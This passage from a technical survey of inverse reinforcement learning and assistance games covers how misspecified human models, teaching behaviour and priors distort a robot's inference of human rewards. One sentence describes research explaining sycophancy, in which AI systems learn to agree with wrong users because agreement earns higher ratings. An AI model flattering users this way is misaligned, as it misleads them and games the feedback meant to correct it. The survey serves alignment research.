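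In Hong and colleagues' example, actions and θ both range from 0 to 1, and people with a higher θ prefer higher actions. One person has a θ close to 0 but enormously overvalues a tiny band of actions at the very top of the range. The band is so narrow that their policy is otherwise almost exactly what the observer's model predicts. An observer who sees only one action, taken from that band, concludes that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, because the overvalued band has to include the action the observer happens to see. More observations would also help, since most of this person's other actions would fit a low θ.

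Their good news is a bound on the average error:

E[(θ̂ − θ\*)²] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̂ is the estimate, θ\* is the truth, and D is the divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, averaged over the states the person visits. The bound has two conditions:

- **Uniqueness.** Only one θ fits the data best when the observer uses the correct human model.
- **Strong log-concavity.** As θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c, under both the real and the assumed policy.

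Log-concavity rules out actions that become less likely as θ rises and then become more likely again. Hong and colleagues expect most natural behaviour to satisfy it, but they give a simple exception, a small grid in which going up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6.

With unlimited data, the assumed model's fit at the true θ falls short of a perfect fit by D, so moving to another θ can improve the fit by at most D. If the fit curve bends by at least c, moving from the true θ to the best-fitting θ, a distance d away, improves the fit by at least cd²/2. So cd²/2 is at most D, which gives the bound. The only curvature this argument uses is that of the assumed model, which the designer can calculate.

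In the paperclip game with β = 1, c is about 1.7. If D is 0.01, the error in θ is at most about 0.11. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the maximum error requires a quarter of the divergence. With β = 10, c falls to about 0.018, and the maximum error at the same divergence is larger than the whole range of θ. A very reliable person makes two paperclips almost every time whether θ is 0.8 or 1, so the likelihood is nearly flat there.

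### Why the two results are compatible

Hong and colleagues also find that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor or in the belief about the dynamics. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems about the same two parameters.

The bakery example shows why it does not. When the robot has to infer both a and b, every pair with a + 0.9b = 1.9 fits equally well. The likelihood is therefore flat along that line, so no positive c exists and the bound does not apply. If the designer tells the robot that a = 0, only b is unknown and the likelihood has a single peak. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 then estimates b at 2.11 instead of 2, and one that assumes 0.949 estimates it at 2.002.

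Hong and colleagues assume uniqueness because they regard ambiguity as a separate question. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. They add that parameters can be close together and still imply reversed preferences. These objections are fair for a robot that has to learn a reward for every possible transition, but they matter much less for one that has to learn a single number in a well-chosen formula. In that case, however, the designer has already specified much of the reward by choosing the formula.

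The guarantee for discount factors is also weak in practice. One of Hong and colleagues' environments has five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person used 0.97 instead, the paper's formula would allow D to be as large as 500. The squared error in that environment cannot exceed 9, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether ordinary biases do much damage.

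### Experiments with simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues simulated human players in three small grids. A player could walk to a distant goal, worth θ = 3, or stop at a nearer waypoint, worth 1, and had to avoid lava on the way. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a direction the player had not chosen. The robot knew everything except θ, and assumed that θ lay between 1 and 4 and that the player was noisily optimal. Some simulated players underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal too readily. Others cared too little about later rewards and stopped at the waypoint.

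The robot's error grew with these biases, but less than proportionally to D. The same pattern appeared in the video game Lunar Lander, where θ was the position of the landing pad and the simulated players either misjudged the power of their thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

The researchers then recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's human model started as a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation. The closer the model came to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position of the landing pad.

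This is evidence that ordinary mistakes need not behave like the adversarial quirk. But the robot had only one number to infer, so the flat directions in Skalse and Abate's theorems could not arise. Mixing in the right answer also guarantees that the model improves in every respect, which is not guaranteed when a designer adds one real bias to a model and leaves out another.

### Assuming Boltzmann when the person is biased

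Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested a wider range of biases in *Human irrationality*. They used simulated people because a real person's reward function is unknown, so the robot's answer can't be checked against it. They changed one part of the planning calculation at a time to produce eight departures from perfect rationality, including Boltzmann noise, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control, loss aversion and several kinds of short-sightedness.

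The main test used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The robot watched up to 30 steps and updated a uniform prior with Bayes' rule. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the robot finally assigned to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and a robot that learned nothing would score 4.16.

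Robots that assumed Boltzmann rationality did far worse than robots with the correct model of the person, and sometimes worse than if they had ignored the person and kept the prior. Log loss is especially high for confident mistakes, and a biased person gives such a robot plenty of evidence for the wrong conclusion. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because they had not looked far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot concluded that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the larger one.

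Knowing roughly how the person was biased helped a great deal. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. For short-sighted people, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. For example, the robot could assume that the person discounted the future steeply when they really ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, or the reverse.

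Chan and colleagues found that when the robot had exactly the right model of the person, an irrational person could reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one. This happened at one or more strengths of every departure from rationality except loss aversion. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder, so the result does not show that a typical bias makes inference easier.

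A simulated driving task shows how a bias can be informative. Drivers who differed in how many steps ahead they planned had to merge into traffic, and the robot had to work out which of four reward functions each driver had.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained by the robot | Similarity of inferred to true reward | Score when a car pursued the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
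| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The robot could have gained at most 1.386 nats of information, the natural logarithm of four. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the robot learned almost nothing from them. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed what they wanted. In the similarity column, 1 means that two reward functions point in the same direction. The scores in the last column differ much less than the similarities do, and the best score came from the drivers who looked five steps ahead. A large error in the inferred reward therefore did not always lower the score much.

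Chan and colleagues also proved that in some environments a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about their rewards, while a Boltzmann-rational person's complete policy reveals everything. But the robot can use this information only if it has a precise model of the person, so even very informative biases are of little use if the designer doesn't know about them. In both the driving task and the random environments, a robot that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality did much worse.

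### Mistakes about what the person could have done

A robot may correctly model how a person chooses and still be wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells two packs of peanuts. The cheaper pack contains more peanuts, but a shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

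Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava, a goal and a reward or penalty for each extra step. The simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and the robot assumed that a Boltzmann-rational person had chosen it from a different set. They ran 24 trials for each type of error. Regret here is the value lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

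| Was the best route open to the person? | The robot's list of the person's options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Includes extra ones | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the highest being 24.7.

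In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. One simulated person wanted to avoid lava and finish quickly, but had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed the person had chosen it over several shorter routes with less lava, so it seemed to be the worst option available. The robot concluded that the person wanted to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible.

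The same can happen in the paperclip game. If the machine has run out of wire for paperclips, a person with θ = 0.9 has to make two staples. A robot that doesn't know this, and assumes the person picks the most valuable of the three moves, makes ninety staples, which gives the person 9 points.

The first two rows of the table cancel out. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either list and the designer is as likely to confuse the lists in one direction as in the other. Under those conditions, every mistake that hurts has a reversed mistake that helps equally. Real designers are unlikely to make both mistakes equally often, because they can easily list options that a person never noticed, while an option they left out may come to light when somebody uses it.

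Freedman and colleagues advise designers to err towards a long list of options, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. This would not have helped with the peanuts, because there the robot's list was too long. They also simulated a person with a more realistic bias, who considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot's list was again too long, and the regret was 0.666.

A robot can also be wrong about what the person knew. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that medical records often omit things the doctor could see at the time. A sensible treatment can then look like a mistake, and the robot may learn a misleading reward function from it. They search for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions optimal. If a small change is enough,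 missing information is a plausible explanation, but the method cannot show that the doctor had that information.

A similar problem affects systems that learn from ratings. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. In its account, the system's model of human preferences is too simple to represent what people value, and agreement and confident writing earn higher ratings than correctness, so the system learns that people want agreement.

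### What a designer can check in advance

A designer can test for some of these problems before the robot interacts with anyone. Using only the assumed human model and the set of possible reward functions, the designer can calculate where the likelihood is flat, as it was for a and b on the bakery route. The designer can also repeat the inference with several plausible human models and see whether the robot's decision changes. In the paperclip game, a rough guess at β is good enough for the person with θ = 0.9, because any assumed β up to 7.2 times the true one leads to ninety paperclips, but it isn't good enough for the person with θ = 0.6.

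Such tests cover only the errors the designer thinks of. They do not measure how far the assumed model is from the real person, which is the quantity D in Hong and colleagues' bound. Measuring D requires knowing both the probabilities of the person's actions and the person's true θ, but for the goals that matter most, θ is what the robot is trying to find out.

Choosing a different kind of evidence can make some errors harmless. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), people compare short stretches of a robot's behaviour, judging each by the reward it contains plus the reward they expect to follow. Two simulated people want the robot to reach the same place, but one wrongly believes the robot can pass through walls. The method can recover a suitable reward function from either person's choices. The designer must still be right about how people weigh the reward they see against the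 reward they expect.

The robot's data sometimes show that its model of the person is wrong. If the person does something the robot believed impossible, Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default. But the worst errors often don't show up in the data. The rewards of 100 and −109 fit the bakery customer's choices perfectly, and two staples look like an ordinary request for staples. Somebody would have to look inside the machine to find out that it had no wire for paperclips.

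## What the person is assumed to expect of the robot

The designer must decide what the person expects the robot to do with what it observes, even if the designer knows exactly how well the person plans. A literal person acts as if the robot were absent, while a pedagogic person chooses actions partly to inform it. The same action can therefore mean different things depending on which kind of person takes it. To interpret the action, the robot needs a model of how the person thinks the robot will interpret it.

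### When teaching pays

In the paperclip and staple game, a literal person makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. A robot that expects this behaviour makes ninety more paperclips if the person makes two paperclips, and ninety more staples if the person makes two staples. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes fifty of each, because a literal person would choose that move only if θ were exactly 1/2.

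Suppose θ is 0.52. If the person ignores the robot and makes two paperclips, those are worth 1.04 points and the robot's ninety are worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the person makes one of each, the pair is worth 1 point and the robot's fifty of each are worth 50, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.04 points on their own move and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

The totals for the three moves show who should teach in this way:

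- two paperclips, then ninety more: 92θ
- one of each, then fifty of each: 51
- two staples, then ninety more: 92(1−θ)

One of each is best when neither 92θ nor 92(1−θ) is more than 51, so when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that when a robot expects a literal expert, the person's best response is sometimes to stop acting like one.

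The violation does no harm in this game because a robot that knew about the teaching would respond to every move in the same way, although it would take one of each to mean that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. Teaching also adds little, raising the average total over all values of θ from 69 points to about 69.3.

Longer demonstrations leave more room for teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid before the robot takes over from a random position. In one example, a literal expert went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, while a teacher visited both valuable areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teacher's demonstrations, even though it assumed that it was watching an expert. It did best when it assumed the person's behaviour was moderately noisy. A robot that assumes perfect behaviour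 predicts the same path under many different reward functions, so the person cannot show it which one is right.

### Whether people teach

People change their behaviour when asked to teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016), 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points. Some participants earned money only for their own score, and they took efficient routes. The others also earned money for the score of a stranger who would watch them and then play on a different grid. This second group went out of their way to walk on safe colours and often looped back, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards more accurately from the people who were teaching.

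Those participants believed they were teaching a person. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, only one of which expected to be taught. Teams with that robot did better when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The researchers had told participants which robot expected teaching, so the pilot is poor evidence that people teach robots unprompted. However, many participants reported behaving similarly with both.

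### Levels of mutual reasoning

A pedagogic person chooses an action by predicting how the robot will interpret it, but the robot's interpretation depends on its model of how the person chooses. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, point out that this produces an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. The designer has to choose where to cut the hierarchy off.

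Lazarski and Fisac stop after four players, each of whom reasons about the one before:

- **The literal person** ignores the robot and usually picks good actions for the task.
- **The naive robot** assumes that it is watching the literal person, as ordinary IRL does.
- **The pedagogic person** predicts how the naive robot will respond to each action and prefers actions that lead to a good joint result.
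- **The pragmatic robot** assumes that it is watching the pedagogic person. The term comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers why a speaker chose those words and not others.

Fisac and colleagues look instead for a point at which further reasoning changes nothing. Leaving out the robot's current action, their rule for updating the robot's belief b is

b′(θ) ∝ [exp(β Q(s, b, a, θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, b, a′, θ))] × b(θ)

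This is Bayes' rule with a Boltzmann-rational person. However, Q includes the value of everything the robot will do later, which depends on its new belief b′, so b′ appears on both sides of the equation. Fisac and colleagues solve for a b′ that satisfies it, working backwards from the end of the game. They assume that the person can work out what the robot currently believes.

In a test of the solution, a simulated person and robot cooked one of four recipes. With β = 5, a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot made the right meal 97 per cent of the time, while a literal person and a naive robot managed 46 per cent. With β = 1, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, because a very noisy person cannot signal much. The robot had the right model of the person in both pairs, so the test did not cover what happens when that model is wrong.

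Some of the signals in such solutions are not obvious. In a cooking game that Malik and colleagues solved, the person wants either tomato soup or a sandwich. The person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and the person who wants a sandwich waits a turn. Adding bread would help with the sandwich, but soup needs bread too. A pragmatic robot infers from the wait that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have started with tomatoes.

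A game may also have several consistent solutions, as with the reversed code for paperclips and staples. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue button to ask for a red object. They expect people to settle on the more obvious code, but their method does not identify which code that is, so the designer still has to choose.

### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fisac show that a naive robot can make it impossible for a person to get what they want. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of four blocks, starting from a stack of two. The person adds a block, and then the robot adds the last one. The wide shape needs both added blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect block loses one.

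A perfectly rational literal person who wants the wide shape always puts a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape has no reason to prefer either position, so the naive robot expects each half the time. Let b be its initial probability for the wide shape. If the person puts a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

P(wide | side) = b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1−b) × ½) = 2b / (1+b)

Lazarski and Fisac call this value the inference ceiling. For b = 0.2, it is 1/3. The robot will not exceed this value after this one action, even if it assumes that the person never makes mistakes.

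The robot builds whichever shape it considers more likely, so it builds the wide one only if 2b/(1+b) is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is lower, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it. When they put a block at the side, the robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its own block on top. When they put a block on top, the robot is certain that they want the tall shape and puts its block at the side. Either way, the pair builds the tall shape and scores 0 instead of 2. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that no single action by the person can correct it.

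The same problem can arise whenever all the best actions for one goal are also best for another. If the true goal has k best actions and the other goal has m, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1−b)). When k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing from the action.

### How a pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling

Lazarski and Fisac's remedy relies on a small asymmetry. Their pedagogic person expects a naive robot that usually makes the best response but sometimes slips. After a block on top, the naive robot is certain that the person wants the tall shape, so it seldom slips. After a block at the side, it is less certain and slips more often. For b = 0.2 and a robot with β = 1, the person's expected scores are:

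| The person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put their block on top. If a pragmatic robot sees a block at the side, it can therefore conclude that the person wants the wide shape, however unlikely that shape seemed beforehand.

Lazarski and Fisac turn this reasoning into an algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response. They prove that it is optimal for perfectly rational players under two conditions. No two goals can share a best signal, and sending a best signal must leave the pair able to do as well as if the robot already knew the goal. The algorithm checks both conditions before it returns an answer. Its running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, so it avoids the heavy computation that assistance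 games normally require.

Few realistic tasks meet these conditions. Each goal needs its own signal, so the person needs at least as many actions as there are goals. The paperclip game has three moves for infinitely many values of θ, and no single block placement could identify one of the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses in the Minecraft experiment. Teaching also loses the person points in the paperclip game, 0.04 when θ = 0.52.

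The remedy also depends on the person noticing small differences between moves. In the block task with b = 0.2, if the person's own β is 1, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's probability for the wide shape only to 0.31, below the naive robot's ceiling. The probability passes 1/2 when the person's β reaches about 2.7. If the person expects a nearly faultless robot, with β = 10, the two moves differ by only 0.0025 points for someone who wants the tall shape, and the person's β would have to be about 545 for the probability to pass 1/2.

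Lazarski and Fisac tested the method by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block task for many priors and values of β. These calculations agree with their theorems, but nobody has yet shown that real people place blocks this way.

### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic robot can go wrong by finding messages in actions that carry none. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to assume teaching that is absent or to overlook teaching that is present. They prove that in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows:

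pedagogic person, pragmatic robot ≥ pedagogic person, naive robot ≥ literal person, naive robot ≥ literal person, pragmatic robot

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic person, so the naive robot does no better with that person. Second, the pedagogic person does at least as well with the naive robot as the literal person does, because Milli and Dragan define teaching that way. Third, the naive robot is the best response to the literal person, so the pragmatic robot does no better with that person. A robot that overlooks teaching therefore does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes it.

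The block task shows the size of the difference. If b = 0.2 and the players make no mistakes beyond what the robot wrongly assumes, the average scores are:

| Person | Naive robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The naive robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape. The pragmatic robot fails half of the literal people who want the tall shape, because that half happen to put their block at the side and the robot treats this as a request for the wide shape. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of people teach. If b were 0.01, about 98 per cent would have to teach.

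How many people teach is an empirical question, so Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the data from Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the naive robot did with people who were teaching. The pragmatic robot was designed for people who teach and was expected to do better with them, but the naive robot was slightly more accurate, although that difference was not significant.

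Part of the reason is that people who try to teach do not always follow the model of teaching. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the naive robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the naive one at 90 per cent, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

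A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's actions much better but did not improve the pragmatic robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan prove with an example that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. In their example, three recorded choices come from people with goal A and six from people with goal B. In each group, a third of the choices are the same ambiguous action, and the rest reveal the goal. A model that matches these frequencies exactly infers goals less well than one that wrongly expects people with goal B to choose the ambiguous action two-thirds of the time. The robot's prior treats the goals as equally likely, although B accounts for twice as many choices, and the second model's error compensates for the error in the prior. With the correct prior, the accurate model would do as well as the inaccurate one did with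 the wrong prior. A designer who improves one assumption may therefore make the robot's inferences worse if the old error was offsetting an error in another assumption.

Simulations by Malik and colleagues suggest that whether the person teaches matters more than whether the robot expects teaching. When a rational person taught, a pragmatic robot and a naive robot that expected a rational literal person both always made the right recipe out of four. When a rational person did not teach, every robot tested made the right recipe only 67 to 74 per cent of the time. This fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers might do better to build robots that are easy to teach than robots that rely on more elaborate assumptions about teachers.

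Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block task, a literal person who wanted the tall shape and got the wrong one could have avoided this by putting their block on top. With the naive robot, a person who wants the wide shape has no such option. The ranking still holds, but Lazarski and Fisac are judging the robots by whether the person has a successful action available for every goal, not by how well people do on average with the actions they actually choose. Their reply is most convincing when the same person uses the robot many times and can learn what it responds to.

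Their case is even stronger if the prior may be wrong. The ranking assumes the robot's prior matches how common each goal is. If the robot starts at b = 0.2 but half of people want the wide shape, the naive robot averages 1 point and the pragmatic robot averages 1.5, even if nobody teaches. In this task, the pragmatic robot does better with literal people whenever more than a third of them want the shape the robot considers unlikely.

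### What the person knows about the robot's beliefs

All of these models of teaching assume that the person has an accurate idea of what the naive robot believes, but real observers may not. *Grounding Insight* (2026) draws on 816 statements from people who had watched learning agents. Many of these people mistook the paper's example of exploration, trying out actions to see what happens, for random behaviour or a failure to learn.

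Even a good teacher can lose track of what the robot has learned. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, study a robot that learns from comparisons between two examples. When the robot picks the comparison, the answer rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities on average (one bit of information). A teacher who knows the answer can pick a comparison that rules out three-quarters (two bits). In simulations, a robot whose teacher knew exactly what it had learned needed about half as many rounds as a robot that chose its own questions. Much of this advantage depends on the teacher keeping track, and it shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons.

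Mirenzi and Admoni's remedy is for the robot to show the teacher a comparison that corrects the teacher's beliefs about what the robot knows. They tested this on 101 people who took turns teaching it with a simulated second teacher. The robot ended up closer to the true reward when it chose its statements to correct the teacher than when it summarised its own beliefs or made no statements. In the rounds that the participants taught, however, corrections did no better than summaries. To choose a correction, the robot needs a model of what the teacher believes about it, which the designer must also specify. Mirenzi and Admoni had the robot assume that people update their beliefs in the same way it does.

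### Learning a code through play

A designer could also leave the meaning of actions open and let the person and the assistant work it out over many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure what this costs in their repeated game, where θ can change from one round to the next. They define the assistance regret over T rounds as

α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (reward actually earned)

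A fixed pair consists of a rule that gives the person an action for each θ and a rule that gives the assistant a response to each action. The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most over the whole sequence of θs. With α = 1, the comparison is with everything that pair would have earned. The guarantee uses α = 1−1/e, so the comparison is with about 63 per cent of that total, the figure mentioned earlier.

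This factor reflects a limit on computation, and it would apply even to a planner who controlled both players. An assistant's policy assigns one response to each human action, and the person picks the action-response pair that is best for the current θ. A new pair adds less value when there are already many to choose from. This property, called submodularity, makes the guarantee possible. To show that the factor cannot be improved, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn a known hard problem into an assistance game. The problem is to choose a fixed number of sets that together cover as many elements as possible, and Uriel Feige proved its 63 per cent limit in 1998. The limit matters only for large games. In the paperclip game, a computer could check all 27 of the robot's policies.

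Coordination affects how fast the players learn. With one planner in control, regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to T^(1/2). When the person and the assistant learn separately, the guarantee weakens to T^(3/4). Halving the average loss per round therefore takes about four times as many rounds with a single planner, and may take sixteen times as many with separate learners.

Separate learners are slower because the assistant has to discover its half of the plan by trial and error. The person's algorithm plans for both players and follows the person's half. Whenever the plan changes, the assistant has to learn new responses. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore design the person's algorithm to change plans rarely and the assistant's to adapt quickly, with a separate learning process for each human action.

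A shared code brings the rate back to T^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Before play starts, the person and the assistant agree on a table that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant. When the plan changes, the person encodes the new policy in their actions and the assistant adopts it. Nobody knows whether learners can reach this rate without such a table. For now, the faster guarantee requires the designer to supply a code much like the one the players were supposed to learn.

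Both sides also need feedback. The assistant needs only the reward for the actions the two of them took, but the person must know what every other pair of actions would have earned, which they can calculate from θ and the reward function. The person must then run an optimisation algorithm on this information, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues offer no evidence that people behave as if they run one.

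The guarantees also require that the sequence of θs does not depend on what the players do. If it does depend on their actions, each new θ may be one that the pair currently communicates badly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that in some games with three human actions, any two learners then fall short of the best fixed pair by at least a quarter of the maximum reward per round, however long they play. People's wishes respond to what an assistant has just done for them, but they seldom change to whatever the pair communicates worst.

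## The prior over reward functions

Even if the designer gives the robot a perfect human model, the robot can infer the wrong reward function, because Bayes' rule combines that model with the prior, the probabilities the robot assigns to reward functions before it sees the person act.

### Two candidates

Suppose the paperclip robot considers only two values of θ, 0.9 and 0.1, and the true value is 0.9. The person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and considers only the value of the first move. The person is then 4.95 times as likely to make two paperclips if θ is 0.9 as if it is 0.1, so each time the person makes two paperclips, the robot multiplies its odds in favour of 0.9 by 4.95. The robot makes ninety paperclips if its probability for 0.9 is above about 0.57, and ninety staples if it is below about 0.43.

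| Prior for θ = 0.9 | After two paperclips | Robot makes | After two more | Robot makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 90 paperclips | 0.961 | 90 paperclips |
| 0.1 | 0.355 | 90 staples | 0.732 | 90 paperclips |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 90 staples | 0.199 | 90 staples |
| 0 | 0 | 90 staples | 0 | 90 staples |

If the prior gives the person's true reward function a probability of 0.1, the robot sees the person make paperclips and responds by making ninety staples, which are worth 9 points to this person, when ninety paperclips would be worth 81. A second observation corrects the mistake, but if the prior were 0, no number of observations could. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that Bayesian methods cover every reward function that fits the evidence, provided the prior gives it some probability. A goal outside Θ effectively has a prior of zero,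 so the robot can't learn it either.

A prior of 0.1 may be correct. If 1,000 people in 10,000 have θ = 0.9, about 606 of them will make two paperclips, but so will about 1,100 of the other 9,000. A robot that responds to two paperclips with staples will then be right nearly two times out of three. The prior is wrong only if the share of people who want paperclips, among those the robot serves, is not 10%, or if the designer left out something they knew about the particular person it is helping.

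### Why both players know the prior

In CIRL, the person knows the robot's prior as well as their own θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of policies as the pair with the highest expected reward under the prior, so the players need the same prior to agree on a pair. The person also needs the prior to predict what the robot will do. Because both players see the same actions, a person who knows the prior and how the robot updates it can work out the robot's current beliefs.

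Suppose someone with θ = 0.9 can repeat the first move until they choose to hand over to the robot. If they know that the robot's prior is 0.1, they make two paperclips twice before handing over. If they wrongly think the prior is 0.5, they hand over after one move and get ninety staples. Few users of a real assistant would know its prior, so the definition's assumption that the person knows it is an idealisation.

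### Why no prior is neutral

A designer who has no idea what people want may use a uniform prior, which gives every reward function the same probability, as Ramachandran and Amir (2007) suggest in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But a prior that is uniform over one way of writing down the reward function is not uniform over all others.

The paperclip game describes preferences by θ, but a designer could equally well use the number of staples a paperclip is worth, θ/(1−θ), or the number of paperclips a staple is worth. Suppose three designers each choose a different one of these descriptions and spread probability evenly over its range.

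| Uniform over | Chance that the person prefers paperclips | Mean of θ | Robot makes, before any evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ, from 0 to 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50 of each |
| A paperclip's value in staples, from 0 to 10 | 90% | 0.76 | 90 paperclips |
| A staple's value in paperclips, from 0 to 10 | 10% | 0.24 | 90 staples |

All three designers meant to assume nothing, but if the person makes two staples and β is 1, the robot in the middle row still has a mean of about 0.66 and makes ninety paperclips.

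A prior that is uninformative about each part of a reward function can also be highly informative about the whole. Suppose the reward in every state is independent and uniform between −1 and 1. For a route through 100 different states, there is only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the average reward per state is more than 0.2 away from zero. The robot therefore starts out almost certain that any two given long routes have similar average rewards.

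Each choice of prior is a claim about what people's goals are like. Ramachandran and Amir also recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most states hardly matter, because both favour rewards near zero. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, since a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses a prior in which the rewards of all states add up to 1, so a higher reward in one state leaves less for the others.

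### Priors hidden in algorithms

Many methods of inferring rewards have an implicit prior. An early algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell looks for a reward function under which the person's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir proved that its answer is the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, if the person acts optimally and the observer knows their whole policy. Rawat and Rust conclude that maximising the margin implicitly assumes sparse rewards, meaning that most states have no reward.

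The log posterior is the log likelihood plus the log prior, up to a constant. For a Laplacian prior, the log prior is a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. A programmer who adds this penalty just to get a single answer is therefore doing the same calculation as one who believes that rewards are sparse.

The penalty matters most when behaviour doesn't determine the reward. In the bakery example, the robot could learn only that a + 0.9b = 1.9, where a is the reward for the walk there and b is the reward for the bakery itself. The person actually cared only about the bakery, so the true value of a was 0. Given unlimited data, a Laplacian prior selects a = 1.9 and b = 0, which has the smallest sum of absolute values. A Gaussian prior centred on zero selects a = 1.05 and b = 0.94, which has the smallest sum of squares. If the bakery closed, the person would rather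 go straight home, which is worth 1 point, but a robot using either prior would still send them the long way round.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified the priors implicit in several other algorithms. Maximum-entropy inference corresponds to a uniform prior, and one version of maximum-margin planning corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Ng and Russell's method also corresponds to a uniform prior when it works from a sample of behaviour instead of a complete policy, so variants of the same algorithm can assume different priors.

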